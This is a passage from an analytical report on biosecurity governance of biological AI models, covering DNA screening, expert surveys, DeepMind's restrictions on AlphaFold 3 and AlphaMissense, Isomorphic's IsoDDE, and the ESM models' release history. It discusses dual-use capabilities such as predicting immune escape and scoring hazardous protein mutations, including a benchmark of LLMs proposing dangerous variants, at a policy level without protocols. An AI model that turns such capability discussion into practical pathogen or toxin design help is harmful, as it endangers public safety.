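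Rivera replies that DNA screening comes late in the process and should not be the only check, because no security measure works every time. Suppose screening misses 10% of dangerous orders, and safeguards on models independently stop half of the attackers before they order anything. Then 5% of attempts would get through instead of 10%. That improvement could justify restricting a model that would help someone make a virus more transmissible, but hardly a model that predicts enzyme stability. So screening is a good reason to leave most models open, but not all of them.

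### How close the models are to dangerous use

An attacker with a promising design still has to produce the agent, test it and release it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and materials. It concluded that the biological tools of the time posed no immediate risk, and that research on the question was immature and often speculative. Curtis and colleagues add that an evaluator needs to know why an attacker would choose an AI model over conventional methods.

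The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) considered three harmful uses of biological models: designing toxins and other molecules, making existing pathogens more virulent, and designing a new virus. According to *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a commentary on the report, the committee thought AI could already design simple toxins but was far from designing new self-replicating pathogens. It recommended watching for particular advances and responding when they arrive. For example, if a model could predictably generate a new virus that can replicate, the government should assess the risk of bioweapons.

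Researchers have since designed 16 working bacteriophages with Evo models, so the claim that AI is far from designing any working virus is out of date. A virus that infects humans would probably be much harder to design. Whether the bacteriophage result meets the committee's condition depends on what "predictably" means.

Lack of expertise is also less of a barrier than it was. In 2024, Curtis and colleagues described a test of whether GPT-4 could write a protocol for the Rosetta protein design software. Its output mostly repeated existing tutorials and contained several mistakes. They concluded that such models would not help a knowledgeable attacker much. By July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* had reported that AI agents could already choose and operate several biological tools. People who can describe what they want in words may now be able to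 use a biological model that only specialists could run in 2024.

A limited version of the developers' view, that most models need no restrictions, is plausible. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience rated the risk of 29 of the 57 leading tools as neither "Red" nor "Amber", and the hundreds of obscure models in Epoch AI's database are probably less capable.

The 13 "Red" tools are harder to explain. If developers chose safeguards according to risk, these tools should be among the most restricted. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that 61.5% of the high-risk tools in one study were fully open source. The study's figures match RAND's, which would make this 8 of the 13. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the rating took accessibility into account, making open tools more likely to be rated "Red". Some of the eight may also have safeguards compatible with openness,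 such as filtered training data. Still, their developers can't defend full openness on the grounds that most other models are harmless.

### Small models

Governments have tended to focus on the largest models. The Biden administration, for example, set a reporting threshold based on computing power. Curtis and colleagues argue that size is a particularly poor guide to risk in biology. Their best example is GEMME, which predicts how mutations affect a protein. They rank it among the most effective models for viral proteins, though a typical laptop can train it in minutes. Rivera notes that GEMME came tenth of 72 models on ProteinGym, a set of tests that compares such predictions with laboratory measurements.

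Protein design shows the same pattern. By Rivera's figures, Google DeepMind used about 640 times as much computing power to train AlphaFold 3 as the University of Washington used for RFdiffusion. But RFdiffusion can design entirely new proteins, which Rivera considers potentially more hazardous than predicting their structures.

If small models can do the same work, restricting a few large ones would mostly inconvenience honest users. An individual developer can similarly argue that an attacker who is refused one model will download another. This is often true when many models have the same capability, but it is a poor argument for releasing the first model with a new and dangerous capability, because attackers have no substitute yet.

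The same examples also weaken the case for exempting academic models from safeguards. A university group can't assume that its model is harmless just because it took little computing power to train. Curtis et al. and Rivera conclude only that evaluators should look at what a model can do instead of how much computing power went into it.

### Vaccines and other defenses

Many dangerous capabilities are also useful in medicine. Vaccine designers stabilize viral proteins so that the immune system responds to them better, and gene therapists modify viruses to reach particular cells. Curtis and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts how tightly a coronavirus protein binds to ACE2, the receptor through which the virus enters human cells. Such a model could help someone identify a more dangerous variant or develop a treatment.

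Computational protein design has produced a COVID-19 vaccine that outperformed AstraZeneca's in clinical tests and won approval in South Korea and the United Kingdom. A model called EVEscape predicts which mutations will help a virus escape immunity, and might have predicted some coronavirus variants before they spread. Open models can also help DNA companies develop better screening as design tools improve.

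These examples show that the tools are valuable, but not how much a restriction would have hindered the work. The scientists who designed the vaccine would presumably have passed any reasonable check on users. A restriction would be more likely to hinder people whom a developer would not think to admit, such as researchers at a small laboratory in a poorer country or a biologist who has never used such a model.

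*Restricted Release of Advanced Biological Models Safeguards Biosecurity*, a position paper from a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, makes the opposite assumption. It argues that only a small community of researchers legitimately needs the most advanced protein models, so limiting them to trusted institutions would do little harm to science. It also argues that open release would reduce the skill and money an attacker needs. The paper considers government regulation, rules that researchers set for themselves, and changes to the models or their training data. It supports open science where the risk is lower.

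The paper's assumption may hold for a model that predicts how to make a virus more virulent, but it does not hold for general protein design tools, which scientists in many fields now use. The two sides could agree about both kinds of model and still disagree about which kind a particular model is.

### The Rosetta Commons survey

Some of the best direct evidence of what protein designers think comes from a survey in Curtis and colleagues' comment. Samuel Curtis ran the survey as a biosecurity fellow at Rosetta Commons. According to Rosetta Commons (2025), its own licensing fund and Sentinel Bio paid for the fellowship. Restrictions might affect the Rosetta Commons consortium's software, while Sentinel Bio, which also funded Epoch AI's database, wants stronger biosecurity.

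In mid-November 2024, a code on the auditorium screen at the European RosettaCon meeting in Denmark linked to a two-minute questionnaire. Curtis later shared it on the consortium's online workspace. Between 48 and 54 people answered each question, about three quarters of them during the meeting, and most were from Europe. Because some respondents might not know the term "biosecurity", the questions after the first used "safety and security" instead.

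Curtis and colleagues describe the results in words:

- Roughly half of the respondents had come across at least one paper or preprint whose safety or security implications concerned them.
- A majority felt confident that they could evaluate the risks of their own research.
- Opinions varied widely on whether safety or security concerns sometimes justify limiting access to protein design tools.
- Most did not find the reasons that developers had given for past limits credible, and some suspected commercial motives.

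The respondents thought that biology carries some risk, and many had seen work that worried them. They were more skeptical of restrictions than of the risks, especially restrictions they had already seen. But a scientist who distrusts one company's reasons for withholding a model might accept the same restriction from an independent reviewer.

The sample is too small and too selective to represent academic developers. Even in a random sample of 54 people, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. These respondents volunteered, and most had traveled to the same meeting. Curtis and colleagues also warn that many respondents may use protein design tools rather than build them. Someone who is confident about the risks of designing one enzyme may not have considered what thousands of strangers could do with a model.

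Answers to an open question about biosecurity evaluations suggest that few respondents had done any. Some had checked individual proteins for toxicity, likely allergic reactions or similarity to known proteins, but nobody described assessing a model. The survey also had no question about why developers' own models lacked safeguards, so its results don't show which developers had considered the risk and dismissed it and which had never considered it.

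### Interviews with 130 experts

Zhang and colleagues found much more concern when they interviewed 130 people from industry, universities, government and policy organizations. They report percentages for all interviewees and separately for academics and policy experts. The last row below is calculated from these percentages.

| Group | Concerned about AI misuse in biology | Want clearer governance | Doubt current DNA screening |
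|---|---|---|---|
| All 130 interviewees | 76% | 74% | 47% |
| 41 academics | 83% | 85% | 59% |
| 17 policy experts | 94% | 94% | 82% |
| 72 people in industry and government | 68% | 63% | 32% |

The academics were more worried than the people in industry and government, which is evidence against the idea that universities neglect safeguards because academics see less danger. More than half of the academics also doubted the screening systems that many protein designers would rely on.

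However, Zhang and colleagues interviewed a very different group, whom they describe as biosecurity professionals. The industry interviewees came from DNA suppliers, screening firms and AI companies, and the academics included staff of Lawrence Livermore, a national laboratory. People who work on biosecurity are likely to take the risk seriously and may also know more about it than a typical protein designer. The interviews therefore can't show whether university developers are more or less worried than developers at protein design companies.

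The questions also differed. In the interviews, which lasted 30 to 60 minutes, one guiding question was which emerging risks or concerns the person anticipated from AI and synthetic biology, and "none" would have been an odd answer. The topic included chatbots and AI agents, whereas the Rosetta Commons survey was about limits on protein design tools. Someone could worry about AI misuse in general, want clearer rules and still believe that a particular university model should be open. Some of the academics made requests close to those of Curtis and colleagues, wanting safeguards that fit easily into their work and don't flag obviously legitimate research.

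### Whether evidence would change developers' minds

Both sides say they would restrict a model that posed a serious risk. The biodesign statement allows for such restrictions, Curtis and colleagues want safeguards to be based on evidence, and the NeurIPS paper proposes restricting only high-risk models. The two sides disagree mainly about what to do while the evidence is missing. The biodesign statement makes openness the default and warns developers against overstating risks to justify secrecy.

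It is uncertain whether developers would keep this promise. Nobody seems to have asked a representative group what result would persuade them to restrict a model. Curtis and colleagues knew of no developer who had decided in advance how much risk would be too much. Chan and colleagues found in 2026 that developers and policymakers still lacked clear, consistent boundaries for the most dangerous capabilities. Without such a boundary, a developer can always regard a worrying result as inconclusive.

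The most useful evidence would come from an experiment comparing what people could do with and without a particular biological model. Rivera called for such evaluations in 2025. Researchers have run similar studies on general AI systems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these studies suggest that the systems help substantially more with weapons development than the internet alone, though larger studies are needed. Those results concern mainly chatbots and can't show what a protein model adds. Making a protein model's designs to test whether they work would be expensive and possibly dangerous, so developers who insist on laboratory proof may be asking for evidence that no responsible scientist would produce.

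Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) partly avoided this problem in *DRYLAB-Bench* by using existing laboratory data. They asked 15 frontier LLMs to propose single changes to proteins in 30 hazardous scenarios, then looked up the measured effects. Without biological tools, about 21% of the proposals were among the most dangerous tenth of the measured variants, compared with the 10% expected from random choices. With tools such as ProteinMPNN and EVEscape, and several rounds of revision, the share rose to about 24%.

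On average, the biological tools added little to what the LLMs could already do, which favors the developers' side. Even that small gain may have come partly from the extra rounds, and a comparison without tools was too noisy to separate the two effects. In one scenario, however, an LLM's proposals went from worse than most of the measured variants to better than nearly all of them after it used the tools. The test also covered only single mutations with known effects, so it provides little evidence about whether a model could help someone design a dangerous virus.

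This is measured evidence of a hazardous capability, but it falls well short of showing that a particular university model makes an attack more likely. Given this evidence, a developer could reasonably leave most models open, but releasing a tool for predicting immune escape without any check would be harder to justify.

Protein Set Transformer's developers released its code and weights after a risk review, so their decision was a documented judgment. But Epoch AI's counts show that such reviews are rare, and the promise to restrict models with identified risks has little effect if developers don't look for those risks.

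## Commercial secrecy and API-only models

Google DeepMind assessed AlphaFold 3's biosecurity risks before launching it in May 2024 and concluded that it could release the model safely. It still kept the code and weights private for commercial reasons. At least some corporate restraint is therefore meant to protect the business and only incidentally keeps models away from attackers. But commercial motives don't easily explain why the company reviewed the model's risks or blocked some viral proteins on its server, since neither step earned it money.

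### What a private server does for revenue and for security

A company that publishes its model weights gives up most of its chance to sell access, because customers can run the model themselves and competitors can build on it. If the company keeps the model on a server, it can charge for each prediction, or let academics use the model for free and reserve the profitable uses for itself.

Keeping a model on a server also makes it harder to imitate. A competitor could still send it thousands of requests and train a new model on the answers, so companies often cap the number of requests and forbid this kind of training. EvolutionaryScale, which offers ESM3 through a server, forbids such training in its *Acceptable Use Policy*, and its *Terms of Use* limit the company's services to noncommercial purposes.

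API-only access helps security because the developer keeps the weights and can log requests, refuse some of them or close a user's account. A few of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought that a server with basic user checks would also make it harder for chatbots and other automated programs to reach the tool. If users can fine-tune the model on the server, the developer can watch for attempts to add dangerous capabilities.

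But most of these benefits depend on work that a company may have no business reason to do. To earn money, it needs accounts, billing and usage limits. It doesn't need to compare requests with a list of dangerous sequences, investigate odd patterns of use or find out what its customers are working on. Without such checks, anyone with a credit card can use the model, whatever their purpose.

Carter and Butchello name several companies that host biological AI tools commercially, including Neurosnap, Rowan, Tamarind Bio and Levitate Bio. They think these companies' access practices may meet some biosecurity needs, although the companies did not build their platforms for that purpose. A billing record, for example, could help the police find a customer after an attack, but it would do little to prevent one.

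An API-only model with no biosecurity checks is still safer than one with open weights because the company can shut off access if there is a problem, though this only helps if someone is looking for one.

### DeepMind's review of AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional structures that proteins form with DNA, RNA and smaller molecules such as drugs. *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (Griffin, Howard and colleagues, 2024) is DeepMind's own account of its risk review. The company's responsibility team worked with the model's developers and outside experts to identify possible harms and benefits and estimate how likely and how large each would be. An internal safety council then reviewed the assessment and commented on the release.

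DeepMind says it consulted more than 50 experts in fields such as virology, DNA synthesis and national security. It consulted them over the whole development of AlphaFold, and began examining the biosecurity effects of AlphaFold in 2020, so some of the experts may never have considered AlphaFold 3.

The reviewers compared the model with what an attacker could already use, including other AI tools and the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of about 200,000 experimentally determined structures, some of them from viruses. They concluded that AlphaFold 3 would not cause "a material uplift in risk" compared with other available structure prediction tools. John Jumper of DeepMind gave Fortune (2024) a somewhat different argument, that the benefits outweighed the marginal risk.

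This was a more serious effort than most developers make. But Griffin and colleagues don't report what the experts advised, whether any disagreed, or how the model performed on any dangerous task, so outsiders have to trust the company's conclusion.

They also write that AlphaFold can't be used to design a new protein, but protein designers with the weights of an earlier version had already run it in reverse to do that. The argument therefore holds better for a server that returns only predicted structures than for the weights, which DeepMind began giving to scientists six months later.

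### The blocked viral sequences

When DeepMind launched the AlphaFold Server, it blocked a small number of viral protein sequences. Griffin and colleagues present this as an experiment, not as something AlphaFold 3 needed. They wanted to learn how to filter requests with few false alarms before more powerful and possibly riskier models arrived.

The block still appears to be in place. According to EMBL-EBI's training page *A step-by-step guide to generating predictions with AlphaFold Server*, a job may fail if its sequence closely resembles one from a restricted viral pathogen. Fewer than 0.1% of jobs fail for any reason, so few honest users can have noticed the filter.

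The server's filter probably doesn't hinder attackers much either. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database welcomes community datasets* reports that the public database now contains more than 350,000 predicted structures of viral proteins from a group at Seoul National University and over 85,000 from the University of Glasgow. These come from AlphaFold 2 and may not include every protein on the restricted list, but someone who wanted a viral protein's structure would often not need the server. The filter also doesn't affect anyone who has obtained the AlphaFold 3 weights.

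### Publication in *Nature* without the code

*Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper on May 8, 2024, without the code or weights. Outside scientists could run the model on a free server, but only for noncommercial work and only for ten predictions a day. They also had to choose small molecules from a fixed list, so they couldn't test new drug candidates. GEN reported that Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's drug discovery spinoff, was meanwhile using AlphaFold 3 to design drugs for itself and its pharmaceutical partners.

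DeepMind openly gave a commercial reason for limiting access to AlphaFold 3. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads its science work, told a *Nature* reporter that the company wanted to make the model accessible while "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". Johnson (2024) quotes this remark in *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source* and notes that DeepMind never said it was limiting access for biosecurity. The server's terms support Kohli's explanation. According to EMBL-EBI, they forbid using the predictions to train other models or to search for drugs by computer through docking and screening.

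Ten scientists, including Wankowicz and Beltrao, objected in an open letter to *Nature*, titled *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, that nobody outside DeepMind could properly check the paper's claims. One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for the journal and had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. DeepMind had published only pseudocode, an outline of the algorithms, and the scientists thought it would take months to turn this into a usable program. They accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but argued that a company that wants the prestige of a journal should meet its standards. They didn't mention biosecurity.

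In Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024), editor in chief Magdalena Skipper defended the journal by saying that *Nature* weighs many factors, including possible biosecurity implications, when it decides whether authors must share code. Skipper was describing the journal's general approach and did not say that AlphaFold 3 was dangerous. But a reader could easily have concluded that the missing code was a safeguard, although the model's developer had given a different account.

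After more than 500 people had signed the letter, DeepMind announced that it would release the model, including the weights, for academic use within six months. It did so on November 11, 2024, according to The Decoder. This quick reversal suggests that DeepMind had withheld the model for commercial reasons rather than for safety, since the letter was about reproducibility and contained no new evidence about risk. The company seems to have weighed Isomorphic's advantage against its standing among scientists.

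Johnson both signed the letter and coauthored the Rosetta Commons comment led by Curtis, so the two critiques shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other. But the case for a commercial motive doesn't depend on them, because Kohli stated that motive directly.

### Access to the weights

When Google DeepMind released the code for *AlphaFold 3*, anyone could download it for noncommercial use, but only academic scientists could get the weights, on request, according to an extract from *Nature*'s report reproduced by Human Progress. The request form now covers noncommercial organizations more broadly, including government bodies and nonprofits. Applicants give their name, country and work email address, and their organization's name and website, but don't have to describe their project. A second page has a single question, about sharing the weights within the organization, according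 to Boston University, which provides AlphaFold 3 to its researchers.

DeepMind aims to answer requests for the weights within two or three business days. It puts a unique identifier in each copy and records the download, so it could probably trace a leaked copy to the person who requested it. Users may share the weights only inside their organization. They may not use the model on behalf of a company or train a similar model on its output.

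This is close to the check that Carter and Butchello recommend before anyone downloads a level 2 tool. It may even be stricter than biosecurity requires, because AlphaFold 3 is similar to their level 1 example, a model that only predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules, although AlphaFold 3 does more.

A license written to protect a business can also serve as a partial safeguard, though an imprecise one. It denies the weights to a scientist at a small vaccine company but probably wouldn't stop a malicious researcher with a university post from getting them.

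### AlphaMissense and AlphaGenome

DeepMind did give safety as its reason for restricting an earlier model, AlphaMissense, which predicts whether changing a single amino acid in a human protein is likely to cause disease. When *Science* published the paper on the model in September 2023, DeepMind released the code but withheld the weights to "prevent use in potentially unsafe applications". Johnson cites a report in *MIT Technology Review* that DeepMind's responsible AI team and an unnamed outside biosafety expert had assessed the decision.

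The quoted phrase doesn't identify any unsafe application. One plausible worry is that a model for scoring mutations in human proteins could also score mutations in viral proteins, helping someone find changes that a virus would tolerate. If that was the concern, DeepMind could have said so without helping an attacker much, because scientists already knew that tools such as GEMME could make predictions for viral proteins.

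Some of the protein designers whose views Curtis and colleagues collected doubted that safety was the only reason for withholding the weights, though they had no direct evidence of another motive. Johnson, who criticized the AlphaFold 3 release, thought the AlphaMissense approach was a reasonable compromise. Other scientists could check the work by retraining the model from the published code, but this would be slow and expensive enough to deter most people with bad intentions. The time and expense would also deter most academic groups, and would not stop a well-funded state program.

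AlphaGenome, a newer DeepMind model, predicts how changes in DNA affect gene regulation. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025) allows noncommercial organizations to use the weights and share them with other noncommercial organizations, as long as they include a copy of the terms. These terms are looser than those for AlphaFold 3. Once organizations share the weights, Google can't know everyone who has a copy.

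The terms for the weights limit business use in detail. Companies may not use the weights even for noncommercial research, and nobody may train other models on them except as the terms allow. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome API Additional Terms of Service* also restrict the hosted version to noncommercial use and forbid training similar models. The terms for the weights are less detailed about misuse. They ban "dangerous, illegal or malicious activities" and exclude residents of embargoed countries, but don't mention pathogens, toxins or biological weapons. The *Acceptable Use Policy* of Biohub, a nonprofit research organization, is more specific. It forbids using Biohub's services to reconstruct sequences of concern or to do research related to biological weapons.

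AlphaGenome's license doesn't show whether DeepMind considered biosecurity, because lawyers write licenses largely to protect intellectual property and a risk review would normally appear elsewhere. The model may also be low-risk, since knowing how human genes are regulated is not an obvious help in designing a virus. In September 2026 Google put a large collection of the model's predictions on a public website, *AlphaGenome Atlas*, which people can use without writing code. The license's ban on commercial use is not evidence of a safety motive, and it should not by itself count as a biosecurity safeguard.

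### Telling the motives apart

A company's motives are hard to observe, but its decisions offer some clues. The table applies four questions to AlphaFold 3.

| Question | Evidence from AlphaFold 3 | Motive it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the limit exclude? | Companies, whatever they want to do | Business |
| Does it lapse when rivals catch up? | DeepMind has relaxed the code license but not the limit on weights | Mostly business |
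| Is there a check unrelated to payment or commercial use? | The server blocks some viral sequences | Safety |
| How specific is the stated risk? | DeepMind found no material increase in risk | Business |

The server's original quota of ten predictions a day was poorly suited to security because it hindered large-scale research, including drug discovery, much more than it would have hindered a small project with a harmful aim. Someone could have predicted the structures of 50 altered versions of a toxin in five days, while a laboratory that wanted to test AlphaFold 3 on 10,000 proteins would have needed almost three years.

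Competition is a less reliable clue. By February 2026, models similar to AlphaFold 3 had come close to matching it, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. One of them, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's open-source Boltz-2, can also predict how tightly a drug will bind to a protein. AlphaFold 3's original code license did not permit commercial use, but by June 2026 Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* code page listed the Apache 2.0 license, which does.

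A developer that cared only about safety could reasonably relax its restrictions as rivals catch up, so doing this does not show that a company was protecting a trade secret. DeepMind judged the risk of AlphaFold 3 by comparing it with other available tools, and by that standard a restriction loses its purpose once anyone can download an equally good model. DeepMind's continued restriction of the AlphaFold 3 weights is stronger evidence of a commercial motive, because it does little for security when open models are nearly as good, but still prevents drug companies from using DeepMind's version for free.

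The blocked sequences are the best evidence that DeepMind also cared about biosecurity. DeepMind had to choose the sequences, build the filter and deal with complaints, and none of this helped Isomorphic sell drugs. The risk review also took staff time, and no law required it. But these measures cost DeepMind little, and because the server is free, refusing a few requests lost it no revenue. Turning away paying customers or delaying a profitable product because of a biosecurity concern would be much stronger evidence that a company cared, but nothing in the public record of AlphaFold 3 shows such a choice.

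DeepMind never described a risk as specific as the disguised toxins in Microsoft's study of DNA screening. It used only a general phrase for the risk from AlphaMissense, and argued that AlphaFold 3 posed no significant added risk.

DeepMind's account of AlphaFold 3 is largely believable. The company said the model was low-risk and that access was limited to protect Isomorphic, and both its review and its later behavior are consistent with this. DeepMind did not cite biosecurity as the reason for the limits, so the case does not support some protein designers' suspicion that companies use biosecurity as a pretext for secrecy. The suspicion fits AlphaMissense better, but it remains unproven there.

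If a restriction both protects a product and reduces misuse, the company's commercial and safety teams will both support it, and even people inside the company may not know which argument was decisive. The weight the company gives to biosecurity would become clear only if the two aims conflicted.

### Isomorphic Labs' private model

Isomorphic has kept its latest system much more private than AlphaFold 3. On February 10, 2026, it announced IsoDDE, a set of drug discovery models, in a 27-page technical report with little information about how they work. Isomorphic reports that IsoDDE predicts drug binding strength more accurately than Boltz-2 and than slower physics-based methods. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University, who is developing open versions of AlphaFold, told Scientific American that it was a major advance but that "we know nothing of the details". Isomorphic's president, Max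 Jaderberg, said the company had no plans to reveal them.

Isomorphic uses IsoDDE to develop its own drugs and has deals with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis that could be worth billions. It has built different versions of the system, including some for its work with partners. Isomorphic negotiates a contract with each partner, which probably protects against outside attackers better than any registration form, because a terrorist group could not easily impersonate a large drug company. The remaining dangers are theft and misuse by an insider, which the company already has strong commercial reasons to prevent.

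Because of this arrangement, outsiders know very little about how IsoDDE could be misused. Software that predicts how strongly a small molecule binds to a human protein could help a chemist look for a poison as well as a medicine, much as Ekins's drug discovery model produced molecules similar to the nerve agent VX.

Isomorphic and Google DeepMind set out their position on biosecurity in DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (July 2026). They say they want to prevent attackers from misusing their models and to help governments and scientists prepare for outbreaks. They report more than 15 partnerships over the previous year and are making models available to trusted partners. Isomorphic has also set up a unit that would work with governments and health authorities during an outbreak, using IsoDDE to design treatments.

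Their safety process involves working out how someone could misuse a model, testing it, adding protections and monitoring its use. They describe the process for "our models, like Gemini", a frontier LLM, and give no results for IsoDDE. DeepMind also said it would not launch a model that reached a critical level of dangerous capability without measures to reduce the risk, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). That promise matters less for a model that its developer never intends to launch publicly. Isomorphic may well have tested IsoDDE for misuse, but its public statements on biosecurity are mostly about using the system for defense.

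### How long the protection lasts

Commercial secrecy has some advantages over the protection a university could offer. A company has a reason to guard its model weights for as long as they are valuable. AlphaFold 3 ran from the start on Google's infrastructure, with support from the company's security teams, whereas the only engineer maintaining a university server may leave after graduating or when a grant ends. Companies also tend to guard their newest models most closely, and those models are the most likely to give an attacker something that isn't already available elsewhere.

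But the protection doesn't last long. DeepMind kept the AlphaFold 3 weights entirely to itself for six months, and other groups had nearly matched the model within 21 months of its launch. The same may happen with IsoDDE. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2 and now leads a nonprofit that continues the work, called it "a new baseline to match" and doubted that private data was essential to its performance. If Corso's group publishes an equally good model, Isomorphic's secrecy will no longer restrict access to the capability.

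A safety restriction would also lose much of its value in that case. But a developer who restricts a model for safety, unlike a company that only wants to stay ahead, has a reason to warn other groups about the danger and persuade them to be careful too.

AI agents could shorten the delay further. In 2024, Wankowicz and colleagues expected that turning DeepMind's pseudocode into a working program would take months. The Frontier Model Forum warned in July 2026 that AI systems may increasingly be able to approximate restricted biological tools from published papers, documentation, test datasets and open-source software. These systems may also help users restore capabilities that a developer removed. If so, withholding a model's weights while publishing a detailed paper will give a company less protection than it did in 2024. Isomorphic's model would be harder to copy because its technical report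 is vague, but that also makes the report much less useful to other scientists.

How a company makes money also affects its willingness to screen customers. A firm with a handful of large partners knows its customers and loses little by turning strangers away. Selling inexpensive subscriptions to thousands of people gives a firm a reason to avoid screening, because every extra check discourages some customers and every false alarm may drive one away. Both kinds of firm have API-only or private models, but the subscription business needs deliberate biosecurity checks far more.

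Companies can also change access to their models without consulting anyone. Google's terms for AlphaGenome let the company alter how people get the weights at any time. Ordinary commercial secrecy has no long-term plan like the one Microsoft and IBBIS made for the DNA screening study. A company might open its model because a rival has caught up, scientists have complained or it has moved on to another product, even if the model is still dangerous.

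The most serious weakness of commercial secrecy as a safeguard is that it protects commercially valuable models, which are not necessarily the dangerous ones. A company will keep a model that finds better cancer drugs private even if it poses almost no biosecurity risk. But a model that predicts how a virus could escape immunity may have few paying customers, so its developer has little commercial reason to withhold it. Many such models are likely to come from universities, which usually have no product to protect.

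Commercial limits on access are therefore useful while they last, but they are not a reliable safeguard for a model that could help cause a pandemic. A company could make them more dependable by promising to repeat its risk review before loosening access and to publish the result. For AlphaFold 3, the natural time for that review would have been November 2024, when people could start running the model outside DeepMind's own server, on computers the company did not control.

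## The ESM models at Meta, EvolutionaryScale and Biohub

Google DeepMind always had a commercial reason to restrict AlphaFold 3, so it is unclear what it would have done without one. The ESM (Evolutionary Scale Modeling) protein models allow a better comparison because an overlapping team built them at a large company, a startup and a nonprofit. Meta released its models openly. EvolutionaryScale, the startup, provided access to its largest models only through a server. Biohub, the nonprofit, later published the weights of a model that EvolutionaryScale had charged companies to use. Biohub reviewed the risks before publishing, which suggests that having a product to sell has more influence on whether developers restrict access than on whether they review risks.

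### Open release at Meta

At Meta, Alexander Rives led a team of about a dozen scientists who trained language models on protein sequences. The largest version of ESM-2, released in 2022, had 15 billion parameters, and anyone could download its code and weights. Meta had no drugs or biology software to sell, so it lost little by giving the model away. In an interview for *Meta axed his AI biology research team* (Goldman, 2024), Rives said, "Meta is not a biotechnology company," and praised its culture of open research.

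Meta does not seem to have left viruses out of ESM-2's training data. *From single-sequences to evolutionary trajectories*, a study of the model's predictions for the virus that causes COVID-19, notes that the training data included the virus's spike protein. Meta also does not seem to have published a biosecurity risk assessment of ESM-2.

Other scientists' use of the open ESM models shows both the benefits and the possible dangers. BioNTech and InstaDeep fine-tuned one of them on spike proteins to predict which new variants would threaten public health. The model flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. Like EVEscape's predictions, these are dual-use.

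Meta disbanded the team in August 2023 during a wave of layoffs, and Rives founded EvolutionaryScale with a core group of former colleagues.

### Servers and licenses at EvolutionaryScale

EvolutionaryScale launched in June 2024 with more than $142 million from investors, including Amazon and Nvidia's venture arm. Rives told Goldman that academics would get open versions of its ESM3 model for free and that drug companies would pay for a commercial version. The firm was a public benefit company, meaning a for-profit with a stated social mission.

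ESM3 came in three sizes. EvolutionaryScale published the weights of the smallest, with 1.4 billion parameters, after filtering viral and other risky sequences out of its training data. It offered the versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters only through its server, Forge, which had its own safety filtering, according to Qureshi and colleagues.

In its launch announcement, *ESM3*, EvolutionaryScale promised to evaluate the risks of its models before public deployment, add precautionary guardrails, communicate the benefits and risks of its research, and keep governments and civil society informed. One way to evaluate these risks is to look only at a model's results for viruses that infect animals or people on a standard performance test, which the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI Chem-Bio AI Model RFI* (2024) describes as a promising approach.

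The rules for using the server served both security and business purposes. During the first trial period, EvolutionaryScale gave priority to applicants whose work seemed most likely to advance science, a criterion that did not test whether they could be trusted. From the start, users had to disclose any work with a "sequence of concern", a term that usually refers to sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. EvolutionaryScale could limit their access in response.

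An attacker would be unlikely to disclose this information. But the company stored everything users submitted and received, so it could have looked for requests that didn't match what a user had disclosed. It also reserved the right to train its own models on users' submissions, so the records had a commercial use too.

The commercial pattern is clearer in ESM Cambrian (ESMC), a second family of models that the company unveiled in late 2024. ESM3 is meant for generating new proteins, whereas ESMC turns a protein's sequence into numbers that other software can use, for example to predict the protein's structure. ESMC also came in three sizes:

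- The smallest, with 300 million parameters, had an open license.
- The middle one, with 600 million, had a noncommercial license, according to EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esmc-600m-2024-12*.
- The largest, with 6 billion, stayed on servers. Under EvolutionaryScale's *Cambrian Inference Clickthrough License Agreement*, customers paid a fee to run it through Amazon's cloud service.

A company worried about misuse might also restrict its most capable model most tightly, so the order alone doesn't show the motive. The license conditions are better evidence of it. According to EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, people who downloaded the open version of ESM3 could not use it for drug development. They also could not use it to train a similar model, even for noncommercial purposes. Like the limits on the AlphaFold 3 weights, these conditions mainly protected the developer's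 business.

### Biohub's open release

In November 2025 the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the physician Priscilla Chan, bought EvolutionaryScale. It did not disclose the price, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg and Chan bet AI can cure all disease* (2025). The team joined Biohub, the initiative's nonprofit research organization, and Rives became its head of science.

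On May 27, 2026, Biohub (2026) released ESMC along with two newer products, ESMFold2 and the ESM Atlas. ESMFold2 uses ESMC to predict the structures of proteins and of the complexes they form with other molecules. The ESM Atlas is a searchable collection of 6.8 billion protein sequences and 1.1 billion predicted structures. Biohub published the weights of ESMFold2 and all three sizes of ESMC under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software.

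Biohub also released a system for designing binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target. Its researchers ran ESMFold2 in reverse, much as protein designers had done with AlphaFold, to design binders for five proteins involved in cancer and immunity. Depending on the target, 36% to 88% of the small binders attached in laboratory tests, as did 15% to 29% of the designs based on antibodies.

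### What the safety team assessed

Biohub's safety team reviews models and tools before release. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* explains that the team considers both biosafety (accidents) and biosecurity (deliberate misuse). The team also compares each product with similar open-source tools.

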